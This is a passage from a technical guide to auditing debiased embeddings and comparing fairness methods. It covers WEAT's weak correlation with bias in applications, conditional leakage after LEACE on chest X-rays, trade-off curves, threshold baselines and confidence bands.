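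The most common score is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each word in a list, such as words about careers, it takes the average cosine similarity with male words and subtracts the average with female words. It does the same for a second list, such as words about family. If these differences average 0.10 for career words and −0.06 for family words, the gap between the lists is 0.16, which WEAT divides by the standard deviation of the differences for all the words in both lists.

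Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT scores predict bias in applications. They made word embeddings more and less biased, then used each version to train coreference systems, which work out whom a pronoun refers to, and hate speech detectors, which flag abusive tweets. If WEAT predicted bias well, embeddings with higher scores would produce systems with larger performance gaps between groups.

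Across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish, the team found no consistent relationship. For coreference, the correlation was moderate with word2vec embeddings and absent with fastText embeddings. For English hate speech, the gap in recall tended to rise with WEAT when the team altered finished embeddings, but to fall when it altered the training text.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two sides of this comparison measured different biases. Some of the WEAT lists were about school subjects, while the coreference test was about occupations. They repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings and took the WEAT words from the application's test data.

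| Application | Correlation with WEAT, original gender lists | Correlation with WEAT, matched words |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender and race | Weak | −0.23 to 0.33 |

The objection was therefore right about coreference, but matching the words did not make the WEAT score useful for hate speech detection. One suggested reason is that a tweet containing a hateful word is not necessarily hate speech, so the detector depends on more than the word's embedding. Even for coreference, systems whose embeddings had a WEAT score of zero were still biased, with an F1 gap of about 0.1 between sentences that matched stereotypes and sentences that contradicted them.

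Language models show a similar dependence on the test data. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a bias score that had correlated strongly with bias in applications when researchers computed both on the same dataset. The correlation almost disappeared when the score was computed on a different dataset (r² = 0.025). *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes later evidence as mixed, with weak correlations in some studies of fine-tuned models and stronger ones in studies of prompting and summarisation. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), bias scores can disagree with one another and can change without any change in the application's behaviour.

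Image search is the main exception. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, found an average correlation of 0.83 between bias in the embeddings and bias in zero-shot retrieval. This is plausible because such a search ranks items by the same cosines used to compute the bias scores. A search engine developer can reasonably use a well-matched score as an early warning, but for anything else it is safer to measure the gaps in the application itself.

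### What the task label already reveals

A probe can also overstate how much an embedding leaks. A hospital that shares embeddings for detecting collapsed lungs expects recipients to learn who has a collapsed lung. Many of those patients will have a chest drain, so someone who knows only the diagnoses can guess who has a drain better than chance. He et al. call this imputation, and it would happen even if the hospital shared only a list of diagnoses.

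The imputation ceiling is the highest AUROC that anyone can reach for the attribute from the task label alone:

imputation ceiling = 1/2 + |β|/2

Suppose that 75 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women are qualified for a job, so β is 0.50. Someone guesses that qualified people are men. There are 10,000 possible pairs of a man and a woman:

- In 5,625 pairs only the man is qualified, and the guess is right.
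- In 3,750 pairs both or neither are qualified, which is a tie.
- In 625 pairs only the woman is qualified, and the guess is wrong.

The AUROC is (5,625 + 3,750/2)/10,000 = 0.75, as the formula gives.

Conditional leakage is what the embedding reveals about the sensitive attribute beyond what the label already reveals. The conditional AUROC measures it by averaging the AUROCs for positive and negative cases, weighted by the number of pairs in each group. This average is 0.5 if the embedding reveals nothing beyond the label.

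The earlier table of job applicants' scores after erasure shows how far these measures can diverge. Qualified men averaged 0.5 and unqualified men −0.5, while qualified women averaged 1 and unqualified women 0. If every applicant scored exactly their group's average, the measures would give the following results.

| Test for gender | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe trained on these people | 0.50 |
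| Ranking everyone by score, with higher scores taken as male | 0.56 |
| Imputation ceiling | 0.75 |
| Ranking people within each qualification label, with lower scores taken as male | 1.00 |

Two common audits would approve this embedding. The first requires a linear probe to score about 0.5. The second requires an attack on the whole population to stay below the ceiling. Yet anyone who knows which applicants are qualified can identify every man. (With scores this tidy, a nonlinear probe could do so without the labels, since no woman scores 0.5 or −0.5. Real scores overlap, so the labels help.)

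He and colleagues prove that an attack can exceed the ceiling only if there is conditional leakage. However, conditional leakage can exist even when an attack stays below the ceiling. When the label and the attribute are strongly associated, most pairs of people who differ in the attribute also differ in the label. Pairs who share a label then have little influence on the overall AUROC, so an attack can succeed on those pairs and still score below the ceiling overall.

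### The chest X-ray case

The 19,237 chest X-rays from New Zealand show this in realistic data. The task is again to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the sensitive attribute is the presence of a chest drain, which reveals an invasive treatment. He and colleagues consider a hospital that shares embeddings with other institutions. One of those institutions knows which of its own patients had drains and uses those records to train an attack that infers whether other patients had them.

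| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No collapsed lung | 170 | 15,871 |

These counts give a β of about 0.77 and an imputation ceiling of 0.886. If every patient with a drain is paired with every patient without one, only about a fifth of the pairs have the same diagnosis.

The main embeddings came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays from other sources. The team divided the data by patient, so no patient appeared in both training and testing. For the attacks in every row of the table except the last, they trained a linear classifier and a neural network and used whichever did better on validation data. All values are AUROCs.

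| Measure | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Drain, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Drain, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Drain, within each diagnosis, linear attack only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

After LEACE, the embeddings pass both audits. A linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, and the attack on all patients reaches 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, the attack still reaches 0.771. This is above the chance threshold of 0.578, which was found by shuffling the drain labels within each diagnosis and repeating the attack 20 times.

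The overall attack also misleadingly makes task-conditional LEACE look leakier than the other eraser, at 0.857 against 0.804, although the two hide drains about equally well within a diagnosis. Task-conditional LEACE is designed to keep the link between drains and diagnoses, and that link raises the overall attack's score.

#### Who bears the loss of accuracy

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUROC by 0.176. Comparisons between patients with and without drains accounted for 0.128 of this drop, while the formula had predicted 0.146 beforehand. A second version of the prediction, which uses the ranking within groups after erasure, gave 0.153. Both predictions were too high because erasure was incomplete on new patients. When He and colleagues added the remaining difference between the group averages to the second version, its error fell to 0.002.

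The loss was very uneven. The next table shows how well the linear classifier distinguished two kinds of collapsed lung from X-rays with neither a collapsed lung nor a drain.

| Patients to detect | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung with a drain | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Collapsed lung without a drain | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

Most of the loss in performance was on patients whom doctors had already treated. A hospital that wants to find untreated patients should give more weight to the second row, where LEACE lowered performance by 0.078 and task-conditional LEACE lowered it by 0.032. Task-conditional LEACE still has an advantage, but a smaller one than the overall figures suggest, because part of what it preserves is the classifier's reliance on the drain as a clue.

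The neural network lost only 0.021 after LEACE. Its scores for collapsed lungs predicted drains with an AUROC of 0.880, almost the ceiling, while the linear classifier's scores reached only 0.569. LEACE had stopped linear models from using the association but had not removed it from the embeddings.

#### Whether better fitting would help

Some of the leakage might come from fitting the eraser on other patients. He and colleagues tested this by fitting the erasers on the embeddings that the hospital would release. After LEACE, a linear attack given the diagnosis still reached 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. After task-conditional LEACE, it reached 0.502 and 0.483, which is about chance. A neural network still reached 0.740 and 0.655, respectively, averaged over the diagnoses. Fitting on the released embeddings thus removes the linear leakage that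 task-conditional LEACE targets, but neither eraser stops a nonlinear attack.

Two other embedding models, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, gave similar results. Their conditional AUROCs after LEACE were 0.671 and 0.648, but these figures understate the leakage because the validation procedure sometimes chose the linear attack. The neural network attack alone reached 0.723 and 0.731. An auditor should therefore report the result of each attack as well as the result for the selected attack.

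#### A method that increased leakage

He et al. also tested orthogonalisation, which other researchers had proposed for removing sensitive information from chest X-ray embeddings. The method predicts each embedding from the patient's attribute and subtracts the prediction. For a two-valued attribute, this amounts to shifting one group's embeddings by the difference between the two groups' averages.

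Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for all others, whether or not they have a drain. Its average is 0.88 for patients with drains and 0.11 for the rest. To make the averages equal, the method subtracts 0.77 from the value of every patient with a drain. A patient with a collapsed lung now has a value of 0.23 with a drain and 1 without. Among patients with the same diagnosis, who all had the same value before the subtraction, the number now identifies everyone with a drain.

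The real embeddings behaved in the same way. The neural network's conditional AUROC for drains rose in all three models:

| Model | Original | After orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

Mean projection and LEACE cannot fail in quite this way, because they apply the same map to every patient without looking up the attribute.

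#### How far the case generalises

The X-ray evidence comes from one hospital and one label-attribute pair. Only 170 images show a drain without a collapsed lung, which leaves 34 in each test set and between one and nine in the attack's validation data. With so few, the team had to select attacks by their overall performance. They had also explored the X-ray data before fixing their hypotheses, so these tests are less independent than those on CelebA, where they had set most of the people aside.

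Conditional leakage also survives LEACE on CelebA. The conditional AUROC was 0.860 to 0.900, and 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained. But the overall and conditional results differed by only about 0.003 on average, because most CelebA combinations have a weak association. An overall attack with a strong neural network is often enough when β is near zero, but the conditional test is essential when β is large.

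### Effects on other attributes

Removing one attribute can strengthen the influence of another. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, trace this to the length of the vector. Consider a query whose vector is (0.60, 0.48, 0.64), where the numbers stand for gender, age and occupation. Its length is 1, so its cosine with the age direction is 0.48. Removing gender leaves (0, 0.48, 0.64), which has a length of 0.80, and the cosine with age rises to 0.48/0.80 = 0.60. In general, if v is the original vector and Pv the part removed, biases at right angles to that part grow by a factor of

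‖v‖ / ‖v − Pv‖.

The factor is 1.25 in this example, but only 1.05 when the gender component is 0.30. If the other attribute's direction is not perpendicular to the gender direction, a second term can raise or lower the bias for that attribute.

The occupation component grows by the same 25%, so this factor alone cannot change the order of search results for a single query. The order changes because it no longer depends on gender, only on age and occupation. The factor matters more in zero-shot classification, because the texts for different classes can have gender components of different sizes, so removing those components raises the scores of some classes more than others.

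Gerych and colleagues propose WRING, which rotates the vector instead of shortening it. WRING replaces the removed component with one of equal length that is equally similar to every group. In one test, they removed gender and then classified hair colour on CelebA. The table shows the accuracy gaps between groups, in percentage points.

| Method | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
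| None | 17.02 | 1.57 | 5.30 | 5.04 |
| Projection | 11.87 | 5.05 | 6.36 | 7.33 |
| WRING | 9.24 | 4.07 | 8.88 | 5.22 |
| FairerCLIP | 11.71 | 13.49 | 12.75 | 13.47 |

All three methods narrowed the gender gap and widened every other gap. WRING did best on gender, age and nose shape, but it widened the skin tone gap more than projection did. FairerCLIP had the largest side effects but also the highest accuracy for the worst-served gender (84.8%, compared with 80.6% for WRING), so a developer who looked only at that figure would choose it.

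In their other experiments, on four datasets, projection changed the bias for other attributes more than WRING did. These experiments measured the size of each change but not its direction, so some of the changes may have been improvements. A developer should record the gap for each attribute before and after debiasing, rather than only how much it changed.

### Groups defined by two attributes

An embedding can hide two attributes separately and still reveal their combination. Suppose there are equal numbers of young women, older women, young men and older men, and the embedding is a single digit, which is 1 for young women and older men and 0 for everyone else. Half of the women and half of the men have a 1, so the digit alone reveals nothing about gender, and the same is true of age. But an employer who selects people with a 1 takes every young woman and no older woman. Someone who knows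 a person's age can also infer their gender from the digit, which is conditional leakage with age in place of the task label.

*Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings* (Bose and Hamilton, 2019) describes a method meant to let users of a service, such as a film recommender, choose which of their attributes it ignores. Bose and Hamilton trained one filter for each attribute against an adversary and averaged the outputs of the filters a user selected. They tested the result with newly trained classifiers instead of the adversaries from training. However, they note that hiding each attribute does not necessarily make the system fair to groups defined by several attributes at once.

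The simplest check is to train a probe to predict the combination as a single attribute with four values. A developer can also fit LEACE to the four values, which removes up to three directions instead of one. That would remove the digit in the example, but it would change the embedding more and require estimating more groups.

Performance gaps need the same check, but they are hard to measure in small groups. If a group has only 20 true cases and the model finds 14, the share found is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A 10-point gap between this group and another may therefore be due to chance. The developer can collect more cases, combine several years of data or report the group's result with its margin of error, but should not drop the group because it is small.

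### The tests in order

1. **Separate the people before fitting anything.** Use one set to fit the eraser, another to train the attacks and a third to test them. Keep all of a person's records in the same set.
2. **Check the eraser on its fitting data.** After LEACE, a linear probe should score 0.5 there. Another value points to a programming error, while 0.5 shows only that the code works.
3. **Attack the embeddings of new people.** Train a linear probe and a neural network, start the network several times and report the strongest result. If the eraser is reversible, reverse it and attack again.
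4. **Compute the imputation ceiling from the test data.** An overall AUROC clearly above it is evidence of conditional leakage. One below it settles nothing.
5. **Attack within each task label.** Give the attacks the true label, and report the AUROC for each label as well as the average. Compare the results with those from the original embeddings and from shuffled attribute labels.
6. **Repeat the attacks for combinations of attributes.** State how many people each combination contains.
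7. **Measure the gaps in the application itself.** Use the target that the developer wrote down at the start, and do not substitute a bias score such as WEAT.
8. **Measure the gaps for attributes that the eraser did not target.** Compare them before and after debiasing, for every attribute with usable labels.

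## Comparing methods by their trade-off curves

After running these tests, a developer may have several debiased models, each with a different mix of accuracy and fairness. A single result describes a method at only one strength setting, such as one number of rounds in INLP or one value of λ in the conditional autoencoder. A trade-off curve shows the method's accuracy and fairness across all its settings.

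### Drawing the curve

1. Fit the method at several strengths, including zero, which is the unchanged model.
2. Measure utility and fairness at each strength on the same validation cases.
3. Plot each result as a point, with fairness on one axis and utility on the other.
4. Delete every point that another point beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. The remaining points form the method's Pareto frontier.

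In the invented results below, fairness is 1 minus the equal opportunity gap, so a score of 0.70 means a gap of 30 percentage points.

| Removal strength | Method A, accuracy | Method A, fairness | Method B, accuracy | Method B, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

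Method A is less accurate and less fair at strength 2 than at strength 1, so strength 2 is not on its frontier. For the same reason, strength 3 is not on Method B's frontier.

Evenly spaced debiasing strengths often produce clumps of similar models with wide gaps between them. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, Wei and Niethammer (2021) instead space the strengths roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. They also repeat the training on several random splits of the data and pool all the models before deleting the dominated ones.

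Wei and Niethammer warn that the usual training objective, error + λ × unfairness, can miss part of the frontier at every value of λ. Suppose three models have errors of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.30, and unfairness gaps of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.10. None dominates another. But with λ = 1 the middle model scores 0.44 and the other two score 0.40, and at any other λ one of those two beats it by more. Wei and Niethammer instead minimise the larger of the two weighted shortfalls from the best achievable values, as the closed-form compromise for CLIP also does. The middle model falls short by 0.12 on both measures, while each of the others falls short by 0.20 on one, so with equal weights this method selects the middle model.

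LEACE has no strength setting. A developer can vary the strength by moving each embedding part of the way towards its erased version, but the resulting trade-off curve is useful only for search and for classifiers that are not retrained. A partial move is reversible, so a linear classifier retrained without regularisation can undo it completely.

### Why one point per method misleads

Method A would look better in a paper that compared the two methods at strength 1, because it is more accurate at the same fairness. Method B would look better at strength 4 for the same reason. The curves cross between fairness 0.70 and 0.80, so neither method is better overall. Method A suits a developer who can accept a gap of 30 points, and method B suits one who needs a gap of 20 points or less.

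In *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) found crossing trade-off curves among four published debiasing methods. They conclude that when curves cross, one method is better than another only within a particular range.

### Distance to the optimum

To get a single number, researchers often choose one model per method and measure its distance to the optimum, an ideal point where accuracy and fairness are both 1:

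distance = √[(1 − accuracy)² + (1 − fairness)²]

Take method A at strength 1 as model A, and method B at strength 2 as model B.

- Model A: √(0.20² + 0.30²) = 0.36
- Model B: √(0.25² + 0.20²) = 0.32

Model B is closer, so it is the better choice. But if the application needs an accuracy of at least 0.78, model B is ineligible and model A is better. Method B at strength 1 would meet that minimum, but it would be only as fair as model A and less accurate. The 0.5-point rule for chatbots is a strict minimum of this kind.

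The formula treats a point of accuracy and a point of fairness as equally valuable, but the definition of a point of fairness is partly a convention. Some researchers measure how far each group is from the average of the groups, rather than from the other groups. With two groups, that halves every gap. Model A's fairness becomes 0.85 and model B's 0.90, and their distances become 0.25 and 0.27, so model A now wins even though neither model has changed.

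The position of the ideal point also affects which setting is closest to it. No setting in the table has an accuracy above 0.82, so a researcher might reasonably put the ideal at an accuracy of 0.82 instead of 1. The closest setting for method B is then strength 4 (0.17) instead of strength 2 (0.21). Han and colleagues show that placing the ideal at an accuracy of 1 favours the more accurate models.

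### Area under the curve

Han and colleagues propose comparing methods by the area under the performance-fairness curve, which doesn't require choosing a model for each method. If straight lines join the frontier points, the area between fairness values of 0.60 and 0.90 is 0.225 for method A and 0.228 for method B. Moving the ideal point does not affect this ranking.

The area weights every level of fairness equally, including levels at which nobody would use the model. Much of method B's advantage comes from fairness levels above 0.80, where method A's accuracy falls to 0.60. If the developer would never go that far, the area should stop at 0.80, and method A then leads by 0.1580 to 0.1565. Han and colleagues call this a partial area and recommend it when some results are unacceptable. The developer should record these limits, like the fairness target, before seeing the curves.

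### Four methods on the biographies

Han and colleagues tested how much the selection rule matters on the biographies dataset, with 28 professions and four groups defined by gender and whether the person's home country is wealthy. The methods were INLP and three kinds of adversarial training: ADV, the standard version; DADV, which uses several different adversaries; and A-ADV, which is designed for equal opportunity.

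Each of seven rules selects one model per method using development data. The table shows each selected model's distance to the optimum on test data, multiplied by 100. Lower is better for these distances. Changes in accuracy and fairness are in percentage points relative to the unchanged model.

| Rule for choosing the model | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 | A-ADV |
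| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 | INLP |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up by at least 5 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 39.5 | A-ADV |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up by at least 10 | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 39.0 | A-ADV |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 | DADV |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down by at most 5 | 41.9 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 43.8 | DADV |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down by at most 10 | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 | ADV |

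Each of the four methods ranks first under at least one rule, so a team could make any of them look best by choosing the rule after seeing the results. By area under the trade-off curve, where higher is better, DADV scored 44.5, A-ADV 44.0, ADV 43.6 and INLP 39.8.

Some of these wins mean little. Under the highest-accuracy rule, all four models were between 81.3% and 81.5% accurate, and INLP won because its fairness on the test data was about three points higher. On the development data, INLP was the farthest of the four from the optimum. The difference between the two datasets was larger than any difference between the methods.

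INLP reached 100% fairness but only 29.8% accuracy under the highest-fairness rule. Professors make up 29.9% of the training biographies, so the classifier had probably learned to label everyone a professor. Giving everyone the same label treats all groups alike, but it makes the predictions useless.

The leads are also small compared with the variation in the results. Under the shortest-distance rule, A-ADV beat DADV by one point, but the standard deviation of fairness was about seven points for both. The half-point difference in area also calls for caution, because Han and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

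### Averaging over groups and professions

Equal opportunity compares the share of true cases found for each group in each profession. With 28 professions and four groups, this gives 112 shares to combine into one fairness score. Han and colleagues first combine the shares across groups within each profession, then combine the results across professions.

One can compare groups by the difference between their results, the ratio of their results, or the result for the worst-off group. Suppose two models find the following shares of the nurses in each group.

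| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Mean distance from average | Lowest share | Lowest share ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Model D | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

Model D is worse than model C for every group, but only the lowest share reflects that. Model D looks fairer by distance, and it passes a rule that no group may fall below 80% of the average, which model C fails. Han and colleagues found the same pattern for paralegals in two real classifiers, the same network after five and nine rounds of training.

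The second step can also reverse a verdict. Suppose one model has a gap of 0.10 in each of four professions, while another has gaps of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.26. The plain average is 0.10 for the even model and 0.08 for the uneven one, so the uneven model looks fairer. The quadratic mean, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, gives 0.10 and 0.13, so the even model looks fairer. Both are cases of the generalised mean,

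M_p = [(v₁^p + … + v_n^p) / n]^(1/p),

with p = 1 for the plain average and p = 2 for the quadratic mean. The larger p is, the more the largest gaps count, and as p approaches infinity only the largest one matters.

In the comparison of the four methods, Han and colleagues used the plain average over groups and the quadratic mean over professions, to give more weight to the least fair professions. This choice is defensible, but it also gives more weight to noise. The training data contain 221 rappers, of whom about 1% are women from less wealthy countries. The test data are less than half as large, so the share of these women that a model identifies may depend on a single person, and the resulting gap can easily be the largest of all. A developer who uses p = 2 or higher should first merge or exclude cells with too few people to measure, and report which ones.

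If the developer keeps the confusion matrix for each group, which counts every combination of true and predicted label, anyone with these counts can redraw the curves using a different measure without retraining a model. Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020) show in *FACT* that accuracy and most group fairness measures are simple functions of the counts.

### Two simple baselines

A debiasing method should first beat the unchanged model when both have been tuned with equal effort. Many methods fail this test. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 methods on eight prediction tasks with seven kinds of model. In 25% of cases, the method made both fairness and performance worse.

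Losing some accuracy to gain some fairness is not an achievement in itself, because anyone can do it by spoiling predictions at random. Fairea, which Hort, Zhang and colleagues presented at ESEC/FSE (2021), a software engineering conference, turns this into a baseline. It replaces a random share m of the predictions with the most common label, for m from 10% to 100%. If the unchanged model has accuracy a and demographic parity gap g, and the most common label is right for a share q of the cases, then on average

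accuracy = (1 − m)a + mq, and gap = (1 − m)g.

In the census experiment described earlier, the unchanged network had an accuracy of 0.843 and a gap of 0.189. Replacing a random 83% of its predictions with "low earner" would shrink the gap to 0.032. About 75% of people in the dataset are low earners, so accuracy would fall to about 0.77. Adversarial training reached the same gap with an accuracy of 0.834. Even its most extreme setting, with an accuracy of 0.799, beat random replacement.

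Chen and colleagues counted how often each method either improved both accuracy and fairness or lost less accuracy than the Fairea baseline for the same gain in fairness. Reweighing, the most reliable method, did so in 77% of cases, and the least reliable did so in 13%. Learned fair representations, the closest of the 17 methods to debiasing an embedding, improved fairness in more scenarios than any other method but also damaged performance the most. The method that most often had the best trade-off did so in only 30% of scenarios.

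Methods also did better on the fairness measure they were designed for. For example, one version of reject option classification, which changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group, is designed for demographic parity. It made both fairness and accuracy worse in 1.3% of cases when fairness was measured by demographic parity, but in 22.6% when it was measured by the average difference between groups in true and false positive rates.

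Fairea doesn't work for every fairness measure. If a model gives everyone the same label, selection rates and detection rates are equal across groups, but error rates differ by as much as the groups' true rates of that label do. Random replacement can therefore widen a gap in error rates, so Chen and colleagues had to leave that measure out.

### Group-specific thresholds

A much stronger baseline keeps the most accurate model and changes only its cut-offs. Suppose a classifier accepts everyone with a score above 0.5, and this finds 80% of the qualified men and 60% of the qualified women. Lowering the women's cut-off to 0.4 might find 80% of the qualified women too, but it would also accept more unqualified women. Each pair of cut-offs gives a point, so one trained model is enough to draw a trade-off curve.

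Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets to compare this approach with five fairness methods, using equalized odds as the fairness criterion. On every dataset, the most accurate model, with its cut-offs adjusted, matched or beat the accuracy of all the other models at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals.

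They give two reasons why earlier papers had reported otherwise. Those papers often required exact equality from the threshold method while allowing the new method some inequality. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so an improvement due to a better model could be mistaken for one due to a better fairness method.

Cruz and Hardt remove the second problem by "unprocessing", which takes a fairness method's scores and chooses the cut-off for each group that maximises accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 0.85 and a gap of 0.20, while a fairness method has an accuracy of 0.83 and a gap of 0.05, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the fairness method's accuracy to 0.84, the ordinary model has the better scores, and adjusting its cut-offs to reach a gap of 0.05 will probably give an accuracy above 0.83.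 If unprocessing raises it to 0.87, the fairness method has the better scores, and the developer should adjust the cut-offs on those. On three of the five census tasks, the model with the best scores came from a fairness method.

This is strong evidence that many published gains disappear when methods are compared on the same terms, but Cruz and Hardt tested only tables of data about people, such as census records, and not images or text. They suggest that thresholds do so well because standard models already estimate the probabilities in such tables almost as well as possible. That may be less true of a classifier trained on embeddings, so a developer should run the comparison, which takes little time once the classifier exists, instead of assuming its result.

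### Why thresholds are hard to beat

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, consider all possible rules for making yes-or-no decisions from the same information about people, including their group. They prove that every rule on the Pareto frontier applies a separate cut-off for each group to the probability of a positive outcome.

The argument is simplest for demographic parity. Suppose an employer's rule accepts a woman with a 40% chance of being qualified and rejects a woman with a 70% chance. Swapping the two decisions leaves the share of women accepted unchanged, so demographic parity is unaffected, but the employer can expect more correct decisions. The original rule was therefore not on the frontier. A rule on the frontier has no such swaps left, so within each group it must accept the people whose chance of being qualified is above a cut-off.

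An eraser computes the new embedding from the old one, so any decision based on the erased embedding could also be made from the original. No eraser can therefore do better than the best cut-offs on the original embedding if the developer knows the true probabilities. In practice the developer has only estimates, and an eraser may do better if it helps the classifier learn. But a developer whose only aim is equal results on one yes-or-no task needs a reason to prefer erasure to cut-offs.

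Thresholds may be unsuitable because they leave the attribute in the embedding, which does nothing for confidentiality, and because they require knowing each person's group when making the decision. They may also be unlawful. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, note that a common reading of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules out different models for different groups, and that US employment law discourages them in hiring. Even where thresholds can't be used, their curve is a useful benchmark because it shows how much the restriction reduces accuracy.

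Wilms and Heitz draw the benchmark by trying a grid of cut-offs for each group and keeping the combinations that no other combination dominates. On the Adult census data, they used 100 cut-offs per group and a plain logistic regression without gender as an input. The resulting curve clearly dominated that of PF-SMG, an algorithm that trains for accuracy and fairness together. PF-SMG had no access to gender either, but its decisions resembled those made with separate cut-offs for men and women, presumably because other features reveal gender. Wilms and Heitz ask whether the law should treat such a model differently from one with explicit group cut-offs.

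A rule on the frontier can still be objectionable. When fairness depends on how decisions affect people, the best rule for one group can be an upper cut-off, which accepts the people least likely to have a positive outcome. In one simulation, a wrong acceptance harms the person as much as a right one helps, while the decision-maker loses only half as much from a wrong acceptance as it gains from a right one. The decision-maker therefore gains on average from accepting anyone whose probability of a positive outcome is above 1/3, but the person gains on average only if it is above 1/2. An upper cut-off was the best rule for one of the two groups over most of the frontier. If the decision were whether to give a medical treatment, this rule would treat the patients in that group who need it least.

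The theorem covers only yes-or-no decisions judged by one fairness score at a time. It does not cover equalized odds, which combines two scores, or a choice among 28 professions, or search. The nearest equivalent for search is the re-ranking described earlier.

### Confidence bands

A trade-off curve drawn from a limited test set is an estimate. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) evaluated one model on two samples from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. For accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, the two curves differed enough that a reader would have thought one came from a worse method.

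Their remedy is a band around the best achievable curve. They first train a single network that takes the fairness weight λ as an extra input, so that one training run gives the whole curve. Then they use separate calibration data to compute intervals for accuracy and fairness. For accuracy, one option is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of

√[ln(2/α) / (2n)]

for n cases and a confidence level of 1 − α. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. With 10,000 cases it is 1.4 points. Other formulas give narrower margins, but many of the differences between methods in this field are smaller than either figure. The margin for a fairness gap is usually wider, since each group contains only some of the cases. If a method's gap lies above the band, the method is probably worse than it needs to be. Inside the band, the difference may be chance.

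Accuracy and fairness are measured on the same test cases, so their errors can be correlated. Defrance and colleagues therefore draw an ellipse around each point instead of separate error bars. To compare two methods, a developer can also resample the test cases many times and compute the difference between the two curves on each sample. This cancels much of the noise, because an unusually hard sample affects both methods. The developer should choose the frontier points on validation data before testing. Choosing them on the test data favors settings that did well there by chance, which makes the curve look too good.

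Fitting a model on a limited sample introduces error that more test data does not remove. Fallah and colleagues derived bounds on this error for linear models that serve two groups, and the bounds hold along the entire frontier at once. The error shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many people from each group. Even if overall performance hardly changes, the error may make one group's predictions worse and the other's better, so the developer ends up with a different trade-off from the one chosen on the curve. When the groups differ greatly and the developer has no other data on their characteristics, Fallah and colleagues recommend sampling similar numbers from each, even if one group is much larger.

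*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) replaces the visual comparison with a formal test of whether an existing model has a "less discriminatory alternative", defined as a model that is at least as accurate for both groups and distributes errors more fairly. The null hypothesis is that the existing model is on the frontier, and rejecting it means that such an alternative exists.

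Such tests normally need the true outcome for everyone, but an employer sees only the performance of the people it hired. Liu (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extends the approach to this case. For some measures of error, the available data can show that a yes-or-no model is off the frontier whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu then constructs a single alternative model that, under every permitted assumption about those outcomes, is more accurate for both groups and no less fair.

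## What a report on a debiased model should contain

A team that has compared dozens of models usually publishes a few results for one of them. Readers can judge that model only if the report also includes the results that would have revealed any problems.

| Include | Error that its absence can hide |
|---|---|
| Model version, fairness target and exact definition of each measure | Two figures share a name but measure different things |
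| Number of people in each combination of task label and attribute | A group has almost nobody in it, or a strong association makes some loss unavoidable |
| Results for every group, before and after | Levelling down, which closes a gap by making results worse for the better-served group and no better for the other |
| Search and classification results on the intended task, including queries that name a group | Neutral queries improve while explicit ones get wrong answers |
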